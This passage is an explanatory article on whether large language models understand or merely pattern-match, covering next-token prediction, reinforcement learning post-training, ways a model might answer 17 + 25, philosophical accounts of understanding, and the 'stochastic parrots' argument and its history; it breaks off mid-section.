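# Understanding versus pattern matching in large language models

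## How does a language model work, and what would "pattern matching" be?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on LLMs. People use them to write, translate, program and do mathematics, but researchers disagree about what lies behind the results. Some hold that a system that answers this well must, in some sense, understand what it processes. Others hold that it recombines statistical patterns from its training text, and that the understanding belongs to the people who wrote that text. This second view is usually called "pattern matching", a term that covers several quite different processes. Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question. *Six misconceptions about large language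 models* (Lin, 2026) sets it aside by distinguishing the ability to use information appropriately across tasks from conscious experience.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The mathematician Geordie Williamson's lecture notes, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), show "I've never tickled an echidna!" as ten tokens, three of which make up "echidna". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. So "17 + 25 =" reaches that model as four tokens, and the token for 17 does not visibly contain a 1 and a 7.

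Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token on its list comes next. In Williamson's toy case, the list has only three tokens and the predicted distribution is (0.01, 0.1, 0.89), so the model assigns the third token an 89% chance of coming next.

Pretraining is the stage at which the model gets good at this. Take a real text t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came, and add up the negative logarithms:

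loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the toy distribution adds 0.12 to the loss if the real token is the third, 2.30 if it is the second and 4.61 if it is the first, so confident mistakes add the most. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, applies the changes, and repeats the process on more text.

The loss never reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose the three tokens follow this context 1%, 10% and 89% of the time. A model that outputs exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.38, the lowest possible, while a model that gives each token a probability of one third has an average loss of 1.10. A model learns something in pretraining only because it moves the loss towards this minimum.

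The crudest way to predict the next word is to count which words have followed the previous ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did this by hand in 1948. He opened a book at random, read until he found a given word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with that new word. This produced strings of English-looking nonsense. Counts of longer sequences soon run out of data because so many sequences are new. When Williamson wrote his notes, for example, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". A model that predicts new sequences well must carry something over from other sentences, and the dispute is about what it carries over.

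Williamson thinks very good prediction requires some sort of understanding. He compares two passages, each with a word missing. The first comes early in a children's story about a monkey, and a reader can only guess the word. The second comes from a proof in a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, and the missing word is the name of a point. A reader who has the previous page and follows the geometry can be nearly certain which point it is, while a reader who doesn't can only tell that it is a point.

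The weak spot in Williamson's argument is the phrase "very good". *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early experiment in which neural networks predicted the output of short computer programs, had already pointed out that perfect prediction would require a grasp of every concept involved, but imperfect prediction can come about in many ways, some of them mostly memory. Real models are imperfect, so Williamson's argument, which concerns where prediction leads in the limit, leaves open how a given model reached its current accuracy.

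### What post-training adds

A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet that produces insults, lies and rambling about as often as the internet does. Companies then train it further, which is called post-training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. For open-ended tasks, developers have recently added rubrics, where another language model grades a response against explicit criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

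Reinforcement learning on checked answers matters most for the question of understanding. It needs tasks where a program can check the result: a maths problem with a known answer, or code with a suite of tests. The model produces several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. If six of eight attempts at 17 + 25 end in 42 and two end in 32 (someone forgot the carry, so to speak), the average score is 0.75, the six lie above it, the two lie below, and the parameters shift accordingly. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximizes as

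E[ r − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model) ]

where r is the 0-or-1 score, E is the average over the model's attempts, and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those it started with. The penalty, whose weight is β, keeps the model from wandering into gibberish that happens to score. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, made the approach prominent: as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, its method starts from a base model and reinforces whatever chains of reasoning lead to correct answers.

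Reinforcement learning can teach a model something new or only bring out what pretraining put there, depending on how attempts are scored, at least in a toy setting. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task simple enough to measure exactly, producing one fixed film quotation. With all-or-nothing scoring, a model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, after some 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, and neither did models in which the team had first pushed the probability close to zero, since training cannot reward an attempt that never occurs. When the team gave partial credit for coming close, however, training could instil behaviour that the starting model had practically no chance of producing.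 Checked maths answers are usually scored all-or-nothing, which favours the view that such training mostly redistributes probability among things the base model could already do. This is weaker evidence about long training on many problems, where success on easy ones may make harder ones reachable.

The common remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" accurately describes each step. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that this is true even of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because their reasoning still runs on token completion. But the remark leaves out a good deal about the systems in use in 2026.

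Reinforcement learning changes what "predict" means. After pretraining, a probability of 0.89 estimates how often a token comes next in human text. Reinforcement learning then favours tokens that led to correct answers, whether or not anyone would have written them, so the probability no longer estimates how often a token appears in any text. The share of training that works this way has grown. A blog post, *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), says it took half of the computing power used to train Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, but gives no source for the figure.

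Products also connect the model to tools. When a model's output triggers a database query and the result goes back into its input, next-token prediction controls a process outside the model. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That gain comes from the whole system and is not evidence that the network understands genomics better.

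A simple training objective does not imply simple processing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, compare training to evolution, whose "objective" of survival and reproduction produced territorial defence and friendship. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complicated processing, but finding out whether it has done so in a particular model requires examining that model.

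### Five ways to get 42

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues concede at the start of *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) that everything a language model does is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count. Used that broadly, the phrase excludes nothing, so we need to distinguish between kinds of pattern matching. The question 17 + 25 can serve as an example.

A model might reproduce the string "17 + 25 = 42" because it appeared in the training text. This is exact recall, and it involves no arithmetic.

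The model might have seen 17 + 24 = 41 in training instead of 18 + 25 itself. It could then add 1 to each number, and so 2 to the total, to get 43. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this reliance on similar examples case-based reasoning in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*.

Blending, or interpolation, combines several examples without copying any of them. For example, if 15 + 25 is 40 and 20 + 25 is 45, we can find 17 + 25 without adding 17 and 25. Since 17 is two fifths of the way from 15 to 20, the answer is two fifths of the way from 40 to 45, which is 42. This works because sums change smoothly as the numbers change.

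A set of partial rules can also add 17 and 25. Under one rule, a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives a number ending in 2. Under another, a number a little under 20 plus a number in the mid-twenties gives a number between 35 and 45. Only 42 satisfies both. Each rule generalizes to sums the model never saw, though neither is addition. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set a "bag of heuristics" and report that Llama 3 8B and three other models do arithmetic in roughly this way.

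The last method is the column addition that children learn. Seven and five make twelve, so the child writes 2 and carries 1; then one, two and the carried one make 4. Even this requires some memorization, since one has to know that seven and five make twelve. Hu and colleagues draw the line by how much must be memorized. Column addition needs the 100 sums of two single digits, which any training text will cover. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 is still feasible, with 10,000 entries. For numbers of up to twelve digits, the table would need 10²⁴ entries, more than any training text could hold.

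All five processes answer 42, so you can't tell from that answer which one produced it. They differ on unfamiliar questions. The table shows what each would do on its own, though a real model may well mix them.

| Question | Exact recall | Adapting a neighbour | Blending | Partial rules | Column addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25, common in the training text | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
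| 17 + 25, missing from the text, neighbours present | a guess | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 17 + 25, with all nearby sums missing too | a guess | unreliable | 42 or close | 42 if the rules reach that far | 42 |
| 1,725 + 2,580, after training on short sums only | a guess | unreliable | unreliable | 4,205, for example | 4,305 |
| 17 + 25 in base 9 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 43, if the carry moves to nine |

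*Learning to Execute* describes a shortcut for adding long numbers, which is to memorize all two-digit sums and add the numbers two digits at a time. For 1,725 + 2,580, this gives the wrong answer 4,205, because 17 + 25 gives 42, 25 + 80 gives 105, and the shortcut drops the carried 1. For 1,725 + 3,142, it gives 4,867, which is correct. The shortcut would therefore get every answer right on a test made up of sums without carries.

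Addition in base 9, where one carries at nine, can also expose models that don't rely on shortcuts. A model that could add any numbers correctly in base 10, column by column, would also answer 42 if it could only carry at ten.

Adapting and blending are the hardest to tell apart, because both lean on nearby examples. They separate where answers jump. Imagine a model that learned its sums from a counter which returns to 0 on reaching 42. On that counter 17 + 24 gives 41 and 17 + 26 gives 1, so a blend of the two gives 21 for 17 + 25. The right answer is 0, and a model that starts from 17 + 26 and takes one away finds it. (Starting from 17 + 24 and adding one gives 42, which the counter never shows.)

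Hu and colleagues ran the experiment in the table's third row. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held back a random selection of sums, the model got all of those right. When they instead held back a solid square of 441 neighbouring sums, accuracy dropped sharply inside the square, even though more than 95% of all the sums stayed in the training set. A model that had learned addition would have done equally well whichever sums were missing. But when the team trained language models to recite the rules of addition and follow them step by step, models that had seen sums of up to five digits handled twelve digits with over 95% accuracy. The same kind of network can therefore end up at either end of the list, depending on its training, and a result for a 2019 model does not establish how a current one works.

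Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching as the substitution of fragments that have behaved alike. This definition is strict enough to predict failures. Suppose the training text shows that 17 + 25 + 3 and 20 + 22 + 3 have the same sum. A learner may then treat "17 + 25" and "20 + 22" as interchangeable, and if it has seen 20 + 22 + 9 = 51, it can answer 17 + 25 + 9. The team uses "coverage" to mean all the questions that such swaps can reach from the training examples. Swapping does not help with questions outside the coverage.

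To test this, they trained networks from scratch on randomly invented operations, which have no algebra to exploit. On questions outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, one in fifty, however long they trained. Inside it, a question became easier as more shared contexts supported the swap. Natural tasks offer other ways to answer. A learner that has the general fact that order doesn't matter in addition can work out 25 + 17 from 17 + 25, but not every model seems to have that fact. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary sums did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A.

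*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that both humans and language models rely on pattern matching for everyday reasoning about causes, because such problems are open-ended and rarely come with clear rules. If that is right, evidence that a model matches patterns does not by itself show that it fails to understand.

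## What would it mean for a language model to understand?

A child who hears that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned down, but may have no idea how wiring can start a fire. As Wei (2026) explains in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, philosophers use cases like this to distinguish knowing from understanding. Understanding also comes in degrees. Saying that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round is enough for a child to get credit for understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but not for a student in an astrophysics seminar.

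Most people in the dispute over language models could agree that understanding comes in degrees, but they disagree about what it consists of. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), traces much of the dispute to background theories of meaning and mind. These theories often go unstated, yet they determine which evidence counts.

### Giving the right answers

On the simplest account, a system understands a subject if it answers questions about it well enough. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a general framework of this kind, in which users can vary the questions, answers and explanations. Only performance on the test counts, so the system's internal workings don't matter. By this standard, a pocket calculator understands addition, at least if the test contains only sums.

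The philosopher Ned Block argued against this idea in 1981 with an imaginary machine, Blockhead, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It would pass a test of conversation without understanding a word. Real language models work differently. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the models store some training text word for word but also produce text found nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorize is limited. Block's argument, however, requires only that a system could give good answers without understanding, not that Blockhead exist.

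Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a case where a model did well on a reasoning test, apparently without understanding the arguments in it. One question argued that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to pick the statement that fit the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people on the test. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove such cues, BERT's score fell to about the level of random guessing.

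A defender of the behavioural account can fairly reply that the first test was bad and the second was good, and much of the work on testing models consists of replacing bad tests with better ones. But Mitchell and Krakauer doubt that this will always be possible, because models with hundreds of billions of parameters can pick up correlations that no human test-writer would notice. If they are right, we can't tell from a score whether a model took a shortcut, and we need some other account of what the shortcut bypasses.

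### Causes and short descriptions

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that understanding depends on concepts, which they define as internal models of categories, situations or events that include knowledge of what causes what. These models let people predict what will happen in new circumstances, work out what would have happened otherwise, test a guess by intervening, and explain themselves to others. The standard example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity. Each theory was simpler than the one before, and Newton's also identified a cause of the planets' motion.

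Evidence of understanding can come from how a system handles unfamiliar situations. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa gives the example of asking in what order to balance a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and grass. Language models answer correctly, although the question was presumably not in their training data. Vafa counts that as a sign of a world model, an internal picture of how things work. He also wants this picture to be consistent from one question to the next, and he argues that it often isn't.

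Millière and Buckner distinguish a modest sense of "world model" from more demanding ones. In the modest sense, relations among the model's internal states mirror relations among things in the world, and the model's success depends on that match. A stricter definition also requires this representation to be consistent as a whole. Another also requires that the system can use it to simulate possible futures without acting. A system could easily meet the modest standard and fail the other two.

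In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer judged that language models lacked the abilities that come with causal concepts, apart from "limited sparks" of them. That verdict, on GPT-3 and its contemporaries, is out of date for current systems, but those abilities are still a valid criterion for understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer also allowed that if huge collections of correlations can predict the shapes of proteins better than any person, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does, they may amount to a different kind of understanding rather than a failed version of ours.

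In the astronomy example, each theory is also shorter than the list of observations it replaces. Some philosophers, including Daniel Wilkenfeld in 2019, consider this central and describe understanding as compression. As Wei summarizes the view, to understand something is to have a compact representation of its structure from which you can recover the relevant information. On this account, knowing column addition gives a better understanding of addition than memorizing a long table of sums, whether the learner is a person or a network.

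One attraction of the compression account is that compression can, in principle, be measured. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss experiments on "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get unseen ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at that point, as the compression account would predict.

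But compactness isn't enough for understanding. A zip file is a compact representation from which you can recover everything, and nobody thinks it understands its contents. The representation must also be usable for explaining, and making it more compact can make it less useful for that. For example, "lightning, or arson, or a campfire, or a power line" is a brief explanation that covers every forest fire, but it doesn't identify what started a particular one. Wei formalizes this point in a logic that gives each explanation a grade. If one explanation has grade 3 and another has grade 2, then "one or the other" must have a grade below 2, so it can support only a weaker claim to understand.

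### Meaning from relations between concepts

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because it has no contact with the things that words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning comes mostly from how concepts relate to one another. They ask us to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, stamps that exist only online, and stamps larger than a house for very large packages. These would all be stamps even though they don't look like the ones we have seen, so the concept must depend on its relations to other concepts. People affix stamps to letters, for example, so that somebody will deliver them.

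Philosophers call this conceptual role semantics. It works well for terms like "force" and "mass" in physics, which get much of their meaning from equations that relate them, such as *f = m·a*, and for words like "justice" that don't name anything you can point at. It also makes it easier to credit language models with understanding, since text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate. On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". As further evidence, Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which distances between words inside a network line up with human judgments of how similar the words are.

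Traditionally, though, the theory requires sensitivity to inferences as well as similarity, as an earlier survey by Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), notes. In the case of "and", someone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" should accept "it is raining and it is cold", and someone who accepts the combined sentence should accept each half. If any word gets its meaning from its role, "and" does. Yet *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" means nothing when a language model produces it.

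For Millière and Buckner, the most serious doubt concerns the word "should". A person who accepts the combined sentence and denies one half has made a mistake. In a model, the second sentence may simply be probable after the first, and it is unclear whether that counts as following the inference or only imitating it. They add that Block's version of the theory, the best known, requires concepts to connect sensory input to behaviour, which language models don't do in any straightforward way. The theory also has an old problem unrelated to machines. If a concept's meaning depends on all its relations, then changing one belief about stamps could change the meaning of everything else.

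Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right about what it takes for words to mean something, understanding can require more than knowing what words mean. A reader can know what every word in a physics problem means and still be unable to work out what will happen.

### Looking for understanding inside the network

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding means grasping how things connect. They look inside language models for the mechanisms that make these connections and sort them into three tiers.

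**Conceptual understanding** means that the model has a single internal signal, or "feature", for a thing, however a text describes it. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It responded to "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and to pictures, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the signal to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The signal therefore affects the model's answers as well as responding to the bridge.

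**State-of-the-world understanding** means that the model links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updates them when the situation changes. **Principled understanding**, the top tier, means that a compact mechanism covers many facts the model would otherwise have to store one by one. This tier overlaps with the compression view.

Under this scheme, there is little point in asking whether language models as a class understand. A model may have a general mechanism for one task and memorized answers for another, and Beckmann and Queloz expect higher mechanisms to work alongside cruder ones even within a task. The account is more useful than a yes or no, but harder to apply, because someone has to examine the model's internals for each task. Researchers also disagree about one of the main tools for finding features, the sparse autoencoder (a second network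 that breaks a model's activity into separate signals).

A signal in a model may vary with something without being *about* it, since a thermometer reading also varies with temperature. Millière and Buckner set out three requirements for representation: the internal state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to be wrong. They use grammatical number as an example. Researchers can test for information by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They can test for use by erasing that information and seeing whether the model starts to choose the wrong verbs. They can test for error by looking at a case where the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" at that moment, and pushing the state back to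 "singular" corrects the verb, then the model had represented the number incorrectly. This is good evidence only if we also have a theory of what the state is for. Millière and Buckner think such a theory would most likely be based on training, which selects states for what they contribute.

### Language and the rest of thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, getting the form of language right, from functional linguistic competence, using language to accomplish things in the world. Noticing that "the keys to the cabinet is in the hall" is bad English takes formal competence, while working out from the corrected sentence where to go for the keys takes functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on the human brain, where one network of areas handles language but not logical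 or social reasoning. They judged that language models had made great progress in formal competence since the late 2010s, but that consistent functional competence was harder and often needed additions to next-word prediction. Post-training and tools, described in the previous section, are such additions.

The split between formal and functional linguistic abilities explains why fluent text is poor evidence of anything beyond fluency. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the split needs more justification, and that two abilities can use different parts of an adult brain without having developed separately. It also isn't obvious that a neural network has this split. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the answer matters in practice, because if the two are entangled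 inside current models, developers may need new architectures or training methods to separate them.

Some of the same researchers have since used the brain evidence to develop an account of understanding. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) begins with sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which reads smoothly but makes no sense. The brain's language areas seem to be insensitive to whether a sentence makes sense. They respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally walking her dog in the park, and severe damage to them can leave a person's understanding of the world intact. The researchers therefore propose that these areas provide only shallow understanding, based on how people talk about things, and that deep understanding requires the brain to send the information to other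 regions, which build models of minds, objects and places.

The evidence for export is strongest for the brain regions that people use to think about other people's beliefs, which become active when someone merely reads a story that involves beliefs. Regions for physical reasoning respond more to verbal problems about objects than to ones about social situations, which also suggests export. For many other regions, there is little direct evidence. The team says that export is necessary for deep understanding but may not be sufficient, since a reader can try to picture a confusing description and fail.

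GPT-2 is their clearest example of a system with only shallow understanding. A language model connected to a vision model or a physics engine most closely resembles the layout of the brain. A model without such parts is not necessarily shallow, because the team cites evidence that models trained only on text can develop similar specializations on their own. They list as an open question whether artificial systems need separate modules at all. A brain scan can show how people build a picture of a situation, but a network might build the same picture some other way.

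### Competence and performance

All these accounts need evidence, but test results can overstate or understate what a person or model is capable of. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model that has only been pretrained may fail because it can't produce an answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons between people and models are also often uneven, because people get instructions and practice rounds while the model gets only the question.

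Success on a test is no more reliable than failure as evidence about understanding. BERT's near-human score came from cues in the wording, and a model may also have seen the test questions in training. Models sometimes define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, which researchers call "Potemkin understanding", so even a good explanation may not show that a model understands.

A model's failure can be hard to interpret. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate," and the test-taker must say what she believes is inside. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label would fool her. One possible explanation is that the model had memorized the test and had no grasp of belief. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2025 follow-up in which many of the errors went away when researchers spelled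 out what the changes imply, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. On their reading, the model could keep track of beliefs but was missing a fact about bags.

That reading is plausible, but it only attributes the failure to a different gap in understanding. A model that has to be told that people can see through transparent things doesn't fully understand transparency. The hint also gives away part of the answer, since there isn't much left to infer once you know that she can see the popcorn.

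If a defender can blame every failure on a test's format or wording rather than on the model's lack of competence, no result could count against the model. This defense has some merit if the defender names the obstacle and the model's score rises when testers remove it without giving away the answer.

### A full glass of water

Suppose we ask a language model what happens when someone knocks over a full glass of water, and it answers that the water spills over the table and the glass may roll off and break. We need to know more about the model to compare the accounts, so we will invent some facts. The model also answers correctly for milk and juice, but it predicts a spill even when the question says that the water has frozen solid. Researchers find an internal state that tracks whether the glass is upright, and changing that state changes the answer. They find separate rules for water, milk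 and juice, but no general rule for liquids.

| Account | Does the model understand? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes, unless the test includes ice | Only the score counts |
| Causal model | Barely | It doesn't represent that water spills because it flows |
| Compression | A little | It has three rules where one would do |
| Conceptual role | Yes, for most of the words | It connects "glass", "full" and "spill", but not "frozen" and "spill" |
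| Beckmann and Queloz's tiers | Up to the second tier | It tracks the state of the glass but has no general principle |
| Export to other systems | Unclear | The tracker looks like a model of the situation, but it may belong to the same processing that handles wording |

New evidence also changes the verdicts in different ways. Suppose the developers add examples about ice to the training data, and the model learns a fourth rule, that frozen water stays in the glass. Its score improves, and "frozen" now has the right connection to "spill". By the compression account, the model has got slightly worse, because it now has four rules with nothing connecting them. If it instead replaced all four with one rule about whether the contents can flow, it would improve on nearly every account, and it would probably get honey right too.

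The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. On that view, no set of rules about liquids can replace physical experience of them.

A physics simulator's strengths and weaknesses are almost the opposite of our model's. It can calculate the spill from a few equations of fluid flow, so it does well on causes and compression, and it can simulate the accident before it happens. But it can't read the question, and it has no concept of a table, a drink or a mess.

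## What does the "stochastic parrots" argument say, and how has it fared?

Two papers lie behind the phrase "stochastic parrot", and people often run them together. The paper that coined it, in 2021, deals mostly with the harms of building ever larger language models. The argument that such models can't understand language comes from a year earlier, when Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to research papers and news stories that described models such as BERT as understanding or comprehending text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

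### The argument from form

For Bender and Koller, a language model is any system whose only training is to predict strings. By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use language for a purpose, such as to inform, to ask for something or to be sociable. Each such purpose is a communicative intent. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is an intent that e can convey.
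2. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.
3. Communicative intents concern something outside language. "Open the window!" is about a window. The something can also be abstract or imaginary, like a bank account or a file system.
4. A language model's training data contain only form, that is, the e's without the i's.
5. The e's alone carry too little signal for any learner to work out the pairs.
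6. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller make the same claim about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses. Conventional meaning gives a listener only part of what a speaker means. In "Never ask two China trips to the same party", for example, she has to work out from the situation that a "China trip" is a person who has just been to China.

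The argument depends mostly on the claim that form carries too little signal for a system to learn meaning from it, which Bender and Koller defend with thought experiments. In the best-known one, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

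Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O has noticed that "coconut" appears in the same kinds of sentences as "mango", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and O can't give her any useful advice.

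Bender and Koller give two simpler examples that don't involve conversation. In one, a model trains on every well-formed Java program on GitHub, but never sees what any program outputs, and is then asked to run one. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photos with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are ridiculously unfair, and argue that the unfairness shows what the training data lack.

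Bender and Koller conclude from the octopus story that O has no link between the word "coconut" and coconuts, and that O will eventually give itself away. The second conclusion needs an extra step. They argue that people keep coming up with new things to say, so O would have to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorize. But a child can use column addition to get the right answer to endlessly many new sums without any idea of what the numbers are counting.

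### The bear, the catapult and the sum

Bender and Koller also tried their examples on GPT-2. When they asked for help against a bear and said they had only sticks, it suggested, "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." When they gave it "Three plus five equals" five times, it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

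That prediction was wrong almost at once. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, weeks before the conference where Bender and Koller presented their paper. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and fewer than 10% of five-digit ones. It had no post-training, so it was purely a language model. Memorized sums don't seem to explain the result, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. But the lower scores on longer sums suggest that GPT-3 hadn't learned a general method for addition either. Partial rules like those Nikankin and colleagues later found in Llama 3 8B would fit both facts.

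Current chatbots can also handle the catapult and bear requests from the octopus example, giving a workable design and standard advice about bears. It is less clear what this proves, because O had heard only two castaways chatting, while language models are trained on text by engineers, hikers and park rangers. Their training data probably also includes Bender and Koller's paper and the debate about it. The success refutes the expectation that models would fail on requests like these, but it doesn't show whether a model's word "coconut" has any link to coconuts.

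Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict them: a system that learns from unpaired text in two languages and translates as well as one trained on translated pairs. But they added that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so it wouldn't necessarily count against them. Language models have since become good translators, but they haven't been a clean test of this. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training text of PaLM, a Google model, although nobody had set out to collect them.

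### The 2021 paper and the dispute at Google

Bender wrote the next paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student. They considered how big is too big for a language model, after the largest had grown from hundreds of millions of parameters to 1.57 trillion in two years. They argue that the environmental harm and financial costs fall hardest on marginalized people, who are also the least likely to benefit. Datasets scraped from the internet over-represent dominant points of view, contain abuse and prejudice, and had become too large for anyone to document. They recommend weighing these problems before building a model and collecting only as much data as the developers can document.

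Whether models understand language matters to the argument because people readily see meaning in fluent text. In one case the paper cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic, after software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew. Because the translation was fluent, it did not look like an error.

The paper defines a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to the probabilities of how they combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper relies on Bender and Koller for the claim that models don't understand language, but goes beyond them in one respect, by denying that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Bender and Koller's 2020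 argument concerned what a learner can get from its data. Researchers can investigate whether a network contains a model of the world by looking inside it.

According to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*, the authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. Google then asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the company's employees. She replied with conditions, and in December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving files outside its systems. The published version lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", and the slides for Bender's talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021) credit three more collaborators who aren't named on the paper.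 The affair did much to make the phrase famous, but it has no bearing on whether language models understand anything.

### Can text connect words to things?

One reply to Bender and Koller is that a speaker's words can refer to things the speaker has never perceived. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw on an old idea from the philosophy of language, that speakers can pass on a name's reference to one another. Many people's only belief about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. When these people use the name "Peano", they still refer to Peano, even though Dedekind is the one who fits their description, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

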